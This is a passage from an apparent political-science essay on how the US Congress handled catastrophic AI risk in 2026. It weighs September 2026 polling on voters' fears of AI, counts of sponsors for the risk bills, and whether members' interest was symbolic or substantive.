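Both measures are better described as small successes than as substitutes for mandatory testing or audits. No member is reported to have cited either one as a reason to reject such requirements. The steering committee became law seven months before the FRONTIER Act existed, so it cannot have been offered to make up for that bill's failure. Both measures give a task to a federal agency and leave AI companies free to carry on as before, which suggests the kind of measure on catastrophic risk that this Congress would accept.

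### What did voters want?

Polls from September 2026 found wide support for slowing AI down. Hashim and colleagues collected these results from several surveys:

- 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 17 percent of both Trump's and Harris's 2024 voters called it almost certain.
- 60 percent thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.
- 60 percent wanted the country to slow AI development to make it safe, even if China got ahead.
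- 80 percent thought mass unemployment from AI was at least somewhat likely.

The answer about China is the most impressive, because the question included the main drawback of slowing down and most people still accepted it. The 17 percent figure is harder to take literally. People who were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity would presumably rank it above every other issue, and hardly anyone did in the open-ended poll from the election.

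AI ranked 22nd among the issues voters considered most important, roughly level with crime. Democrats kept their campaigns focused on the cost of living.

When most voters want AI reined in but don't feel strongly about it, members of Congress have a strong reason to make statements but only a weak reason to do more. A candidate who promised to rein in AI would please most voters, and few of them would check whether a bill had left committee. Trump's allies saw the same opportunity. A political committee funded by Trump attacked a Colorado Democrat for supporting data centers, even though Trump was promoting them.

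Congress can act on issues that voters rank low. The House passed the bill on DNA screening standards even though most voters have never heard of them. Public opinion matters more when a bill faces organized opposition, because leaders then need a reason to accept the conflict. Most voters favored action in September 2026, but few cared enough to give Johnson or Thune that reason.

### Which answer fits which members, and when?

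The strongest argument that the interest was symbolic is that so few members sponsored the bills. The three bipartisan catastrophic-risk bills that were formally introduced had only 11 known sponsors among them, about 2 percent of Congress, according to records from June to September 2026. The Kids Online Safety Act had 75 cosponsors in the Senate alone. Cosponsoring a bill doesn't require a committee chair's support, floor time or a presidential signature, so Cruz, Johnson and Trump could not have prevented members who said Congress must act on AI from signing on.

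A member might have had good reasons not to join these bills, such as thinking the Hawley-Blumenthal bill was badly drafted, objecting to the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws, or waiting for Thune's bill. Mark Warner's request in September also shows that some Democrats who had not joined these bills were backing another one. The count therefore understates how many members wanted a law, though probably not by enough to suggest that a majority did.

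The best argument that the interest was substantive rests on the bills' terms and their sponsors' behavior. Hawley opposed a president of his own party on a subject that few voters ranked highly. Obernolte and Trahan each gave up provisions that their own side wanted, and all six sponsors wrote binding duties into their bills before the subject became popular. Mayhew's theory can explain a speech about extinction much more easily than months of negotiation over how to license auditors.

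The answer also depends on the date. In 2025 the interest in catastrophic risk was serious but came from a handful of members. By July 2026, House members from both parties had produced detailed bills. The September warnings then drew in many more members. Most of them at first offered only statements, but by December several had started writing bills.

Trahan's record shows how hard it is to tell whether the late proposals were substantive or symbolic. Removing the override of state laws in November made her bill harder to pass before January but gave Democrats a stronger starting point for 2027. She argued in an op-ed that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails, while Moran told Republicans that safeguards could help them win that year's election. Both appealed to their parties' electoral interests, as someone who only wanted to take a position would, but a sponsor who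 needs hundreds of colleagues to vote for a bill has to make the same appeal.
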